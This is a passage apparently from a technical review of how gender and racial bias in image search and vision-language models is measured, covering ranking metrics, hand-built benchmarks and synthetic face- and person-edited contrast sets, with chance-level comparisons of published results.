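MaxSkew@K is the largest of these values over all groups, again averaged over queries. Smith and colleagues set each group's desired share to its share of the whole dataset and ignored photographs without a gender label. With two groups and a desired share of one half each, MaxSkew@K cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

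COCO's validation set, the part that researchers usually use for such tests, has 5,000 photographs. By their captions, 1,275 show men, 539 show women and 3,186 have no gender label. A random ranking knows nothing about gender, but its labelled results will still show mostly men, with an expected bias of

(1,275 − 539) / (1,275 + 539) = 0.41

Smith and colleagues measured 0.37 for a random ranking at *K* = 5 and 0.40 at *K* = 10. The score is slightly lower at *K* = 5 because a query with no labelled results counts as 0. The probability that the first five results all lack labels is 0.637⁵, or about 10.5%, which lowers the expected score to 0.36. For ten results, the probability is 1.1% and the expected score is 0.40.

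### A search model that cannot see gender

Smith and colleagues also tested a search model that never looks at a picture. It compares the query with the photographs' captions by counting the words that they share, and gives rare words more weight than common ones (a method called TF-IDF). Since the researchers had replaced all the gendered words with neutral ones, the model could not favour men or women as such. They call it a theoretically fair model, and these are some of its scores beside those of CLIP and a random ranking:

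| Ranking | Bias@10, all photographs | Bias@10, equal numbers of men and women | MaxSkew@25, all photographs | MaxSkew@25, equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Word counts | 0.24 | −0.08 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| CLIP | 0.23 | −0.06 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

On both measures, CLIP scores almost the same as a model that cannot see the people in the photographs, probably because both are good at finding the right kind of scene. A search for skateboarding returns skateboarders, who are mostly men in COCO.

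CLIP has a Bias@10 of 0.23, where a positive score means that the top ten results show more men than women. A random ranking scores 0.40. CLIP scores lower because many COCO captions describe food, animals or empty rooms, and a good search for these returns photographs without people, which count as 0. A random ranking returns some people for nearly every query. Neither CLIP's positive score nor its gap from the random ranking therefore shows whether CLIP favours men or women.

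CLIP may respond to the people in the pictures to some extent, and this comparison could not detect it. Two models can reach the same average in different ways. Also, the word-count model can't use gendered words, but it can use words associated with them, such as "makeup", which remain in the captions.

### Why balancing the totals is not enough

When Smith and colleagues reduced the number of men in the set to equal the number of women, Bias@K fell to about 0 for every ranking, but MaxSkew@K hardly changed. Bias@K averages signed values, so opposite stereotypes cancel out. Suppose a search for skateboarding returns 18 men and 7 women, and a search for cooking returns 7 men and 18 women. The values of δ are 0.44 and −0.44, which average to 0. MaxSkew@25 is ln(0.72/0.5), or 0.36, for both queries, so its average is also 0.36. Bias@K therefore detects only an overall preference for one gender.

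MaxSkew@K has the opposite weakness. It is never negative, so chance differences in either direction push it up. When the desired shares are equal and the more common gender makes up 0.5 + *d* of the results,

MaxSkew@K = ln[(0.5 + *d*) / 0.5] = ln(1 + 2*d*)

Drawing 25 people at random from a balanced set is much like tossing a coin 25 times. The share of heads has a standard deviation of 0.5/√25 = 0.1, and its average distance from one half is about 0.8 standard deviations, so *d* averages 0.08. Since ln(1.16) is 0.148, and the average of a logarithm is slightly below the logarithm of the average, the expected score is about 0.14, which is what Smith and colleagues measured. For *K* = 100, the same calculation gives about 0.075, and they measured 0.07.

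A score of 0 at *K* = 25 is impossible on a balanced set because 25 people cannot be split evenly between two genders. CLIP's 0.24 corresponds to about 16 people of the more common gender in the first 25 results, and the chance level of 0.14 corresponds to just over 14. CLIP therefore exceeds chance by about two people per search, and the word-count model does too.

### Test sets built by hand

Researchers who cannot trust COCO's mix of photographs can collect a more balanced one. *VisoGender* (Hall, Abrantes and colleagues, 2023) contains 690 photographs of people in 23 occupations, with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. A third of the photographs show one person with an object, such as a doctor with a stethoscope. The others show two people, such as a doctor and a patient, in all four combinations of gender.

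In one task, the model must choose between "the doctor and her patient" and "the doctor and his patient". CLIP was right for 92% of photographs of one person, but for only 36% of those of a man and a woman, where guessing would give 50%. In these mixed pairs, it was right 35 percentage points more often for female professionals than for male ones. Together, the 36% accuracy and the 35-point gap imply that CLIP picked "her" for just over half of the women and about four fifths of the men. BLIP-2, a captioning model, was right for 60% of the mixed pairs and did slightly better for men.

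In the search task, the model is given a gender-neutral query ("the doctor and their patient") and ranks 20 two-person photographs for that occupation, ten with a male professional and ten with a female one. Hall and colleagues conclude that all six models they tested return men more often. This is probably right for CLIP, whose Bias@10 of 0.16 means 5.8 men in the top ten results and is more than three standard errors above 0. But two of the other models, SLIP and FILIP, scored 0.00 and 0.03. The MaxSkew scores are even weaker evidence, because CLIP's are close to what a random ranking of ten men and ten women would give. CLIP had a MaxSkew@5 of 0.27 and a MaxSkew@10 of 0.18, and the expected values for a random ranking are 0.28 and 0.15.

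Requiring equal numbers also affects which occupations are in the set. Hall and colleagues left out plumbers because they could not find five suitable photographs of a female plumber with a male client. The most gender-imbalanced occupations are therefore the most likely to be missing.

Another hand-built set, PATA (Protected Attribute Tag Association), has 4,934 photographs in 24 kinds of scene. *DeAR* (Seth, Hemani and Agarwal, 2023) labels them by gender, race and age, and provides positive and negative captions for each scene. One positive caption is "photo of a smart engineer" (quoted in *debiaSAE*, 2024). *DeAR* counts every photograph whose similarity to the caption exceeds a threshold, rather than the top *K* results, and then computes the skew as before. A model is biased by this measure if one group makes up a larger share of the matches for a positive or negative caption than of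 the photographs overall.

PATA was built because earlier work on removing bias had relied on FairFace and UTKFace, two collections of cropped faces. A cropped face shows nothing that would make a caption right or wrong, so it can't reveal whether a model makes more mistakes for one group than another. In a fuller picture of someone drinking water, the bottle shows that a caption about alcohol is wrong, and a model that chooses that caption mainly for one group is biased. Smith and colleagues also object that results on cropped faces may not carry over to ordinary photographs. On COCO photographs of one person, a version of CLIP that some of the same researchers had earlier debiased on FairFace had a MaxSkew@25 of 0.29, against 0.27 for ordinary CLIP. The comparison is rough because the two models used different image networks.

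### Tests of chatbots that accept images

Most tests from 2025 and 2026 concern conversational models that can describe a picture or answer questions about it. For *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) collected 700 photographs from Google Images, ten for each combination of two genders, five races and seven occupations. They asked the models to choose an income, education level, political leaning and religion for the person in each photograph. GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused at least 98.8% of the time, and the researchers counted these refusals as unbiased. LLaVA, an open model, answered and estimated higher incomes for men.

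The models did not refuse to describe the photographs. Huang and colleagues collected 16 descriptions of each one and looked for words that were significantly more common for one group than for a reference group. Some models used "doctor" more for men and "nurse" more for women, although the set had equal numbers of male and female doctors and nurses, which is some evidence of a stereotype. But the words that stood out for Asian people included "laptop", "desk" and "statue", and those for White people included "pasta" and "seafood". These words most likely describe objects in the photographs rather than reflect stereotypes about the people. With only ten photographs per combination and 16 descriptions of each, one photograph that contains pasta can make the word "pasta" significant.

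The researchers also counted words from published lists of stereotypes about each group. Gemini used 17.4 such words per thousand for women and 10.0 for men. The two lists contain different words, so it is safer to compare models on the same list than to compare women with men. On the list for women, GPT-4o used 11.7 per thousand and LLaVA used 7.7.

Refusals have since become a problem for the whole approach. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, sampled 300 prompts from each of four existing bias tests. GPT-5 gave no usable answer to 49–97% of them, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 81–100%. The researchers therefore attached a face from FairFace as if it were the user's own photograph and asked for something unrelated to it, such as a story about an imaginary person, and no model refused.

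All 20 models tested wrote different stories for different users. Characters were more often mechanics when the photograph showed a man and nurses when it showed a woman. On a scale from 0 (no difference between groups) to 100, the gender score for stories was 14.5 for GPT-5 and 48.0 for InternVL3.5-14B, the highest. When the models answered exam questions instead, GPT-5 scored 0.5 and no model scored above 3.5. Like MaxSkew, this scale has no negative values, so small scores may be just noise.

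Cropped faces help here because they leave little scene for a model to respond to. But the result does not show exactly how the photograph affects the story. A model may make the main character a woman to match the user, which the researchers accept as harmless personalisation, and then give her a stereotypical job because of what it learned from text.

### The person and the scene

In photographs that are not cropped this way, the scene can still affect bias scores. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) made small changes to the photographs in four widely used tests, including one based on COCO, without altering anything about gender. Hiding 10% of the objects or slightly blurring the background shifted bias scores by up to 175% for models that generate text and up to 43% for versions of CLIP. These are the largest shifts, and a small change to a score near 0 can be a large percentage.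 Still, a measure of how a model responds to gender should not depend so much on the background.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*. They argue that in real photographs, clothes and settings vary along with the person, and they single out the photographs in VisBias.

The problem can be written out. Let *f*(man, *s*) be a model's average output for a man in scene *s*, for example how often it calls him "confident", and let *P*(*s* | man) be the share of the photographs of men that show that scene. The difference between the model's average outputs for men and for women is then

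Σₛ *P*(*s* | man) · [*f*(man, *s*) − *f*(woman, *s*)] + Σₛ [*P*(*s* | man) − *P*(*s* | woman)] · *f*(woman, *s*)

The first sum is the effect of the person on the model's output, with the scene held fixed. The second is the effect of the different scenes in which men and women appear. A real photograph shows one person in a scene, so it can supply *f*(man, *s*) or *f*(woman, *s*) for that exact scene, but not both. A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of the total, but it doesn't show how much of the total comes from each sum.

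Which of the two sums matters depends on the task. A captioner that calls a woman a man because she is holding a snowboard is wrongly using the scene to infer gender. A search for snowboarders should use the scene, so the model is biased only if it tends to rank men above women when their photographs match the search equally well.

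## How synthetic contrast sets are made

To make a synthetic contrast set, researchers start from a photograph or a generated scene, redraw part of it to show a different person, and discard failed edits. Methods differ mainly in how much of the picture they redraw, which determines what the images in a set still have in common.

### Editing a photographed person

Smith and colleagues made their set, GenSynth, from 11,541 COCO training photographs. Each photograph shows exactly one person, according to COCO's bounding boxes, and has captions that specify a gender for that person. If a photograph showed two people, it would be unclear which one the word "woman" in a caption referred to.

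The researchers cropped each photograph to the rectangle around the person and gave the crop to InstructPix2Pix with four instructions for each gender. Three used the word "man" or "woman", as in "Turn this person into a woman", and the fourth was "Make this person more feminine" or "more masculine". They ran each instruction at guidance scales of 9.5 and 15. The guidance scale controls how strongly the text steers the denoising. A low value sometimes left the person's gender unchanged, and a very high one made the picture look unnatural, so they tried both values and later used a filter to select among the results. Four instructions, two values and two genders give 16 edits per photograph, or about 185,000 in all.

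The researchers then put each edited rectangle back into its photograph. They had also tried editing whole photographs, but the results were worse and contained invented details. But a rectangle around a skateboarder also contains the skateboard and some of the street, which InstructPix2Pix can change too. It also changes the person's body and clothes as well as the face.

Both images in a GenSynth pair are edited, including the one that keeps the original gender. If an unedited photograph of a man were paired with an edited image of a woman, a model could distinguish them by the traces that editing leaves. Editing both images leaves traces in both, though not necessarily to the same degree. Men appeared in 62.6% of the photographs that ended up in GenSynth, so 62.6% of its images of women were made from photographs of men, while only 37.4% of its images of men were made from photographs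 of women. If changing a person's gender leaves more traces than keeping it, the images of women will have more traces on average.

The captions have to change along with the pictures, so Smith and colleagues swapped gendered words using the same 14 word pairs they had used to label the photographs. The word "her" is a problem for any such list because it corresponds to both "his" and "him". The published list pairs it with "him", which would turn "her teeth" into "him teeth". In the published examples of neutral captions, however, "her teeth" correctly becomes "their teeth", so the software presumably treats such cases separately. The researchers used the gendered captions only to check that the edited images still matched their descriptions, not to measure bias.

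### A filter that looks at neighbours

Many of the edits looked wrong or did not change the person's gender. To remove these, Smith and colleagues used CLIP to turn every original and edited picture of a person into an embedding. For each edit, they found the *K* = 50 pictures with the closest embeddings and computed two shares:

*P*(real) = unedited pictures among the 50 neighbours / 50

*P*(gender) = neighbours of the intended gender / 50

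An edit was accepted if *P*(real) was above 0.08 and *P*(gender) was above 0.5, so it needed at least 5 unedited neighbours and at least 26 neighbours of the intended gender. The reasoning is that a convincing picture of a woman should resemble both real photographs and other pictures of women.

Here is an invented example, in which InstructPix2Pix has made three attempts to turn the same man into a woman:

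| Attempt | Unedited neighbours | Female neighbours | *P*(real) | *P*(gender) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A convincing woman | 7 | 33 | 0.14 | 0.66 | Accepted |
| A woman with a smeared face | 2 | 41 | 0.04 | 0.82 | Rejected |
| A person who still looks like a man | 9 | 18 | 0.18 | 0.36 | Rejected |

The researchers kept a photograph only if at least one edit towards each gender was accepted. About a third of the photographs met this condition. For each of these, the researchers picked one accepted edit per gender at random.

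A threshold of 8% is stricter than it sounds, because there are 16 edits for every original. If the comparison includes all of them, unedited pictures make up only 5.9% of it (one in 17), so the filter requires slightly more real neighbours than an edit would have if originals and edits were thoroughly mixed.

The gender test presumably counts an edited neighbour as the gender named in its instruction, even if the edit failed. A group of similar failures could then push each other over the threshold.

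The filter can also remove only flaws that affect CLIP's embeddings. When Smith and colleagues repeated the procedure with DINO, a network trained on images without captions, it separated real pictures from edited ones much better. They had to widen the search to 5,000 neighbours and accept any edit with a single real picture among them, and even then far fewer photographs passed. Edits whose CLIP embeddings resemble those of real photographs may therefore be easy to detect with another network. This matters more when testing a model with a different image network than when testing CLIP itself.

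### Generating a whole set from captions

Editing photographs works only for scenes that someone has photographed. To study combinations of attributes, such as race and gender, *SocialCounterfactuals* (Howard, Madasu and colleagues, 2024) instead generates whole sets from text.

Each of their captions has the form

prefix + attribute 1 + attribute 2 + occupation

as in "A photo of an Asian female doctor". They used four prefixes, 260 occupations, six races, two genders and five physical characteristics. Every set contains all the combinations of two kinds of attribute for one prefix and one occupation:

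| Attributes combined | Captions per set | Caption sets | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | 6 × 2 = 12 | 1,040 | 12,480 |
| Physical characteristic and gender | 5 × 2 = 10 | 1,040 | 10,400 |
| Physical characteristic and race | 5 × 6 = 30 | 1,040 | 31,200 |
| Total | | 3,120 | 54,080 |

To show all the doctors in a set in the same room, the researchers combined Stable Diffusion with a technique called Prompt-to-Prompt. At each denoising step, Stable Diffusion's cross-attention calculates how much each word of the prompt should influence each part of the picture. These weights strongly influence where things appear. Prompt-to-Prompt uses the same weights for several pictures during a share *p* of the steps, so that the word "doctor" affects the same region in all of them.

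A high value of *p* keeps the layout of the pictures nearly the same but prevents some changes to the person from showing properly, while a low value lets both the person and the room change more. Changing body shape probably requires a lower *p* than changing skin tone. Since no single value suits every change, Howard and colleagues drew *p* at random between 0.1 and 0.9 and made 100 attempts at each set. They also extended Prompt-to-Prompt, which had worked on pairs, to generate a whole set at once. The process produced 5,408,000 images.

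Three filters then reduced the number:

1. CLIP had to give every image a cosine similarity of at least 0.2 with its caption, and the images in a set had to have a similarity above 0.2 with each other.
2. A classifier removed sexual and other unsuitable images.
3. CLIP had to be able to detect the intended attributes in enough of the images in a set. To decide how many were enough, the researchers labelled 100 sets by hand for each pair of attribute types and chose thresholds that matched their own judgements.

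The final collection has 170,832 images in 13,824 sets. Image sets outnumber caption sets because several of the 100 attempts at the same captions could pass. Sets of 12 passed far more often than sets of 30.

None of these filters directly checks that the background stayed the same. The image-similarity filter comes closest, but 0.2 is a low threshold for two pictures of the same occupation, so the match between scenes depends mostly on Prompt-to-Prompt. The third filter may also affect who appears in the set, because it favours people whose race, gender or build CLIP recognises easily, and these may be the people who best match CLIP's learned associations with their group.

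Howard and colleagues' images show a full range of people in each occupation, but the scenes are not real. In an image of a doctor, the hospital, the uniform and the stethoscope all reflect what Stable Diffusion associates with doctors.

### Replacing the whole person

Hirota and colleagues kept the real scene and replaced the whole person. They masked the largest person in each photograph and had an inpainting model fill the gap. They also masked the second largest if the rectangle around that person covered more than 55,000 pixels, a little under a fifth of a typical 640-by-480 COCO photograph. The prompt was the photograph's caption with the gender word changed, so "a man with a dog" might become "a woman with a dog".

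One reason for using inpainting was an ethical objection to changing the appearance of real people without their consent, as an editor like InstructPix2Pix does. Inpainting replaces the photographed person with an invented one.

An inpainting model may lose the object that the person was holding, add one that the caption does not mention, or dress women in brighter colours than men. Hirota and colleagues therefore made 30 versions of each photograph for each gender, ten at each of three guidance scales (7.5, 9.5 and 15). They gave every version three scores. The first is prompt adherence:

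prompt score = cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the new image and its caption

For object consistency, they ran an object detector on the new image and the original and computed

object score = 2 × objects found in both / (objects found in the new image + objects found in the original)

Suppose the detector finds a skateboard, a backpack and a dog in the original, and a skateboard, a backpack and a handbag in the new image. Two objects match, so the score is 4/6, or 0.67. A perfect match scores 1.

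For colour fidelity, they shrank both images to 14 by 14 pixels, which removes the details but keeps the colours, and computed

colour score = 1 / √[Σ (colour value in the new image − colour value in the original)²]

where the sum runs over all the colour values of all the pixels. The score rises as the colours get closer.

The three scores have different scales, so the researchers ranked the 30 versions on each score and chose the version with the lowest sum of ranks. A version ranked 2nd, 5th and 4th (total 11) would beat one ranked 1st, 1st and 12th (total 14). This favours versions that do well on all three scores over those that excel on two and fail on the third.

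Ranking always selects one version for each gender, so every photograph stays in the set and the mix of scenes does not change. But even when all 30 versions are bad, the best one stays. Smith and colleagues instead use thresholds, which remove bad edits but change the mix. They note that their filter favours simple scenes.

The colour score also limits what the researchers can change. It brings the colours of the new person's clothes closer to those of the original person's, which is useful if the generator would otherwise put women in pink. Hirota and colleagues had to leave this score out when they used the method to vary skin tone, because the edit was meant to change a colour.

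The selected images go into two datasets. The augmented set keeps every real photograph and adds a generated image of the missing gender. In the fully synthetic set, generated people replace the photographed ones for both genders. Both sets have equal numbers of men and women in every scene. But if the original collection has 2.3 photographs of men for every one of a woman, about 70% of the women in the augmented set will be generated, compared with about 30% of the men. A model could then learn to associate traces left by the generator with women. In the fully synthetic set, these traces appear with both genders because everyone is generated.

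### Repainting skin and hair

Replacing the whole person also replaces the clothes, which are often the best clue to someone's job. Abdel Magid, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *They're All Doctors* that a model should learn to recognise a doctor by clothing, equipment and surroundings, and ignore skin colour or body type. They therefore kept the clothes and repainted only the visible parts of the body.

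LLaMA, a language model, wrote about 8,300 captions for roughly 270 professions. One example is "A chef garnishing a dish in a professional kitchen setup". It was instructed to include specific equipment, tasks and places. The captions could not mention gender or race, and simple text-processing rules removed any such words that appeared.

SDXL Turbo, an image generator, then drew three scenes for each caption. Its prompts added randomly chosen details about the camera shot and the person's nationality, age, gender, skin colour, body type and hair, because otherwise all the chefs might have looked alike. A second network divided each scene into regions and masked the hair, face, arms and legs. The inpainting version of SDXL then filled the masked regions four times, each time from a new random description of a person. Three scenes per caption and four versions of each scene give about 100,000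 images. The researchers made a second set of similar size for subjects other than professions.

This kind of contrast set is looser than the others. Smith and colleagues show every scene with both a man and a woman, but here the four randomly described people could all be women. The groups balance only on average over many scenes, and its creators deliberately tilted the random choice slightly towards minority groups.

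They also tried to limit the generator's own stereotypes. They found that SDXL relied less on stereotypes when the prompt specified the person's gender and other attributes. A prompt for a "CEO" may produce mostly men, for example, but "female CEO" specifies the gender. They also used negative prompts, which list things to leave out of the image, such as makeup and jewellery. They kept the descriptions of people out of the captions. CLIP later trained on images of all the different people with the same neutral caption, so the text did not distinguish between them.

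The edited images still contain clues to the original person's gender. SDXL Turbo draws the original scene with a man or a woman, and that person's clothes and pose stay the same when the face changes. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that both can act as proxies for the attributes they are trying to vary.

### Changing only the face

Chen and colleagues narrowed the edit further in FOCUS, a set for testing conversational models. They chose eight real photographs for each of six occupations: CEO, doctor, cook, nurse, teacher and lawyer. An image editor then produced ten versions of each photograph, one for each combination of two genders and five races (White, Black, Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern). The set has 480 edited images.

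Chen and colleagues edited the photographs with Gemini 3 Pro Image, also known as Nano Banana Pro, without cropping them or drawing a mask. They used the same long written prompt each time and changed only the target group, for example from "White male" to "Asian female". They instructed the model to keep the background, camera angle, lighting, posture, clothes, expression and approximate age, to change mainly the skin and features of the face, and to avoid caricature. Hair and accessories could change if the face would otherwise look out of place.

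A written instruction controls the edit less strictly than a mask, because the editor may not follow it exactly. Chen and colleagues report small unintended changes to hair, collars, apparent age and sometimes the background. The average change outside the face was about a sixth of the change inside it.

All ten versions use the body and clothes from one photograph, so in five of them, and in half of FOCUS overall, the face is not of the same gender as the person photographed. This mismatch hardly matters for a doctor in a loose white coat, but it may be obvious for a lawyer in a fitted dress. The researchers analysed the two halves separately to see whether it affected their results.

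### How much of the picture to change

The methods differ in what they redraw and in how they deal with failures:

| Method | Starting picture | What changes | What stays | How it selects images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | COCO photograph | The rectangle around the person | Everything outside the rectangle | Thresholds on 50 neighbours |
| Howard and colleagues | None | The whole picture | The approximate layout | Three filters on 100 attempts |
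| Hirota and colleagues | COCO or OpenImages photograph | The whole person | Everything outside the mask | Best rank among 30 versions |
| Abdel Magid and colleagues | Generated scene | Hair, face, arms and legs | Clothes, objects and background | Detailed and negative prompts |
| Chen and colleagues | Real photograph | The face, and hair if necessary | Clothes, body and background, with small changes | One fixed instruction, then quality checks |

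Redrawing more of the person makes it harder to tell what a model is responding to. Let *f*(gender, *c*, *s*) be the model's output for a person in clothes *c* and scene *s*. Suppose the generator gives the man clothes *c*₁ and the woman clothes *c*₂. The difference between the two outputs is then

*f*(man, *c*₁, *s*) − *f*(woman, *c*₂, *s*) = [*f*(man, *c*₁, *s*) − *f*(woman, *c*₁, *s*)] + [*f*(woman, *c*₁, *s*) − *f*(woman, *c*₂, *s*)]

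When an edit changes both the person and their clothes, the difference in a model's output combines the effects of both changes, and the image pair gives only the total. For example, if the generator dresses the man in a suit and the woman in a cardigan, a model may guess a higher salary for the man because of the suit. Changes in pose, makeup and expression can cause the same problem. An edit that changes this much brings back some of the confusion between person and scene that contrast sets are meant to remove.

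A narrow edit keeps the clothes the same, so the second bracket is zero. But the first bracket then depends on what the person in the original image was wearing. If *c*₁ is a dress, the first bracket compares a woman in a dress with a man in a dress. The model has probably seen few men in dresses during training, so its output may reflect the unusual combination more than anything it has learned about men.

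Smith and colleagues tried a crude version of the narrow edit for comparison. They replaced the face in each photograph with a random face of the target gender from FairFace. CLIP identified the intended gender in only about two thirds of the resulting images. The hair, body and clothes still belonged to the original person, and the new face did not match the angle or lighting of the photograph. Newer editing tools can match the angle and lighting, but they cannot make a new face match the body without changing the body too.

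The best width for the edited region therefore depends on the purpose. If the aim is to test whether a model guesses different salaries for two faces, the suit has to stay the same, so a face-only edit is better. Natural-looking people matter more when training a captioner on photographs of skateboarders, which favors a wider edit, and loose everyday clothes cause fewer conflicts. Small figures are another reason to edit more than the face, because a face a few pixels wide contains little detail for an editor to use. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing photographs with clearly visible faces, which is easier for 48 portraits than for thousands of COCO scenes.

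### What newer editors have changed

Better image editors have reduced the number of attempts needed to get a usable image. Smith and colleagues made eight edits for each gender, Hirota and colleagues made 30, and Howard and colleagues made 100 attempts at every set, because most of the output was not good enough. Chen and colleagues could generate one image of each person and use it. Their editor also follows long instructions about what to leave unchanged, so they could edit whole photographs. Smith and colleagues had got poor results when they tried this with InstructPix2Pix.

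Chen and colleagues used a preview version of a commercial service that Google can change or withdraw, so others may be unable to reproduce the images exactly, although they can still use the 480 finished ones. To find out how much the choice of editor mattered, the researchers remade a quarter of the set, 120 images from 12 photographs, with OpenAI's gpt-5-image.

Newer editors still make unrequested changes. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent open models: FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit. Each model applied 20 instructions to 84 portraits from FairFace, one for every combination of seven races, two genders and six age groups, producing 5,040 images in total. The instructions asked for things like a doctor's appearance or a wheelchair, and none asked for a different race, gender or skin tone. Two vision-language models then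 compared each result with the original.

The three editors lightened skin in 62% to 71% of the images. The figure was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people but 44% for White people. The vision-language models probably overstate the lightening. On a scale where 3 means no change and higher scores mean lighter skin, the models' average scores for a sample of 500 images were 3.46 to 3.64, depending on the editor, compared with 3.18 to 3.22 from human raters. But the human ratings also differed significantly by race.

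If an editor also lightens skin when told to change gender, a Black man's female counterpart may have lighter skin than he does, and the pair will differ in two attributes. Editing both members of the pair helps only if the editor lightens both equally. Seo and colleagues partly fixed the problem by changing the prompt. They had a model describe the person's skin tone, facial structure, eyes, nose, lips, hair and distinctive features, and put this description before the instruction. With FLUX.2-dev, the score for unwanted changes of race, which runs from 1 to 5, fell by 1.48 points for Black people and 1.23 for Indian people. It hardly changed for White people, for whom there had been little to correct. Such a description could preserve skin tone in a gender swap, but in a race swap it would have to leave out the features being changed.

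Unwanted changes also depend on who is in the original photograph. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found that most editors carried out instructions about equally well for men and women and for people with lighter and darker skin. But they made more unrequested changes to photographs of men, and in one of the two collections tested, dark-skinned men fared worst with every editor. Most editors also changed older faces more than younger ones. A set made mainly from photographs of young White people may therefore look more consistent than one made from photographs of a wider range of people, even with the same editor and instruction.

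## Controlled tests: changing the person and keeping the scene

When every scene in a test set appears once with a man and once with a woman, a model that responds only to the scene cannot favour one gender. Any preference must come from the part of the picture that the edit changed. Most models tested this way do respond to that part, but the strength and direction of their preference depend on the question asked.

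### Image search on edited COCO photographs

Smith and colleagues tested five search models on the 3,973 COCO photographs that had passed their filter, and then on GenSynth, the 7,946 images made by editing those photographs. The models were CLIP, two versions of OpenCLIP (an open reimplementation trained on LAION data), and two models that other work had tried to debias. Of those two, DebiasCLIP had extra training on cropped faces, and CLIP-clip is CLIP without the 100 embedding dimensions that correlate most with gender. The researchers searched with gender-neutral captions and scored the results with MaxSkew, which rises as one gender's share of the top results grows beyond its share of the set.

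| Model | MaxSkew@25, originals | MaxSkew@25, edited pairs | MaxSkew@100, originals | MaxSkew@100, edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| CLIP-clip | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| DebiasCLIP | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| OpenCLIP (LAION-400M) | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| OpenCLIP (LAION-2B) | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The models differ by up to 0.06 on the original photographs but by only 0.02 on the edited pairs. CLIP-clip's lead over CLIP shrinks from 0.04 to 0.01. Smith and colleagues infer that much of the gender bias researchers measure on ordinary photographs comes from backgrounds rather than the person's gender.

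This is plausible for CLIP-clip. Dimensions that correlate with gender in COCO probably also carry information about sports and kitchens, so removing them would weaken the model's response to those scenes. But CLIP-clip may also lead on the originals because its 100 dimensions were chosen using COCO's training photographs, and the test photographs come from the same collection.

### How low the scores should have fallen

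If backgrounds were the main cause, the scores on the edited pairs should be much lower than they are. Smith and colleagues do not calculate how low they would be. If a model's similarity scores did not depend on the person, both images in a pair would be equally similar to any query and would rank next to each other. The first 25 results would be 12 complete pairs and one image from a thirteenth, for a score of ln(0.52/0.5), or 0.04. The first 100 results would be 50 complete pairs, for a score of 0.

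Real edits also introduce accidental differences, which could separate a pair's two images in the ranking. If these differences were unrelated to gender, they could at worst scatter the pairs completely, giving the same score as a random ranking.

| Ranking | MaxSkew@25 | MaxSkew@100 |
|---|---|---|
| A model that ignores the person, with perfect pairs | 0.04 | 0 |
| A random ranking of a balanced set | 0.14 | 0.07 |
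| CLIP on the edited pairs | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| CLIP on a balanced sample of the originals | 0.26 | 0.20 |

CLIP's 0.18 means that about 60 of its first 100 results show the more common gender, compared with about 61 on the balanced originals. Matching the scenes therefore changed the results by about one image in 100. The background cannot explain the remaining imbalance, because it is the same for both genders. It may still matter more in the original photographs than this small change suggests, because editing may have added new differences between men and women while it removed the old ones.

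CLIP could be responding to several things inside the edited rectangle. It may associate skateboarding with men and rank a man above a woman on the same skateboard, which is the bias the test is meant to detect. The edit may also have changed something the caption mentions. If the edit replaced a suit and tie with a blouse, a search for "a person in a suit and tie" should rank the man higher.

The other possibility is that CLIP responds to flaws in the edits, which could produce rankings that look like a stereotype. Most of the original skateboarders are men, so most images of female skateboarders required changing the person's gender, while most images of male skateboarders did not. In kitchens, where women are over-represented, this imbalance is weaker or reversed. If changing a person's gender leaves more flaws than keeping it, and CLIP ranks flawed images lower, then searches for skateboarding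 will favour men even if CLIP does not associate skateboards with gender.

Splitting the results by the gender of the person originally photographed could separate these explanations. A model that associates skateboarding with men would score the male version of every skateboarding scene higher, whereas a model that scores flawed images lower would favor whichever version kept the original gender. Averages over all queries cannot distinguish the two, so the cause of CLIP's remaining score is still unknown.

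### Combinations of race and gender

Howard and colleagues used their generated sets to test six search models: CLIP, OpenCLIP, SLIP, ALIP, LaCLIP and FLAVA. For each occupation, they searched all the images of that occupation with a neutral query such as "a construction worker". The part of the collection that varies race and gender has 12 combinations of the two, and they looked at the first 12 results. A fair share is one image per combination, so MaxSkew@12 is the logarithm of the number of results that show the most common combination.

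They report that all six models are significantly skewed. They give average race-gender scores for three of the models, measured on a fifth of the occupations. FLAVA scores 0.98, CLIP 1.02 and ALIP 1.40. CLIP's score corresponds to about 2.8 images of the most common race-gender combination, and ALIP's to about four.

A random ranking would do no better than CLIP. Among 12 images drawn at random from 12 equally common groups, the most frequent group appears twice 31% of the time, three times 52% of the time, and four or more times 16% of the time. The expected MaxSkew@12 is about 1.02, so only ALIP's average is clearly above chance.

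CLIP's ranking is not random, though. For several occupations it scored 0 because each of the 12 combinations appeared exactly once, which a random draw would produce about once in 19,000 attempts. CLIP probably ranks a whole matched set together in some cases, as a model that ignores the person should, and strongly favours certain groups in others. The average hides this difference, so the results for individual occupations are more informative.

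For "doctor", SLIP, OpenCLIP, LaCLIP and ALIP returned mostly men, but OpenCLIP favoured Asian men while the other three favoured Indian men. CLIP returned slightly more women than men and no Black women. A test of gender alone would have missed the difference in race among the first four models. The absence of Black women from CLIP's results is weaker evidence, because any given combination of race and gender is missing from 35% of random draws of 12.

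Howard and colleagues also measured gender skew separately for images of each race. CLIP's skew was nearly twice as high for Indian people as for Latino people, while SLIP and ALIP had their highest skew for Middle Eastern people. Some of this variation may be due to chance, since even a random ranking would have an expected gender skew of about 0.19 with 12 results. Still, the comparisons suggest that a model's gender bias on images of one racial group may not reliably predict its gender bias on another.

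### Conversational models and ambiguous scenes

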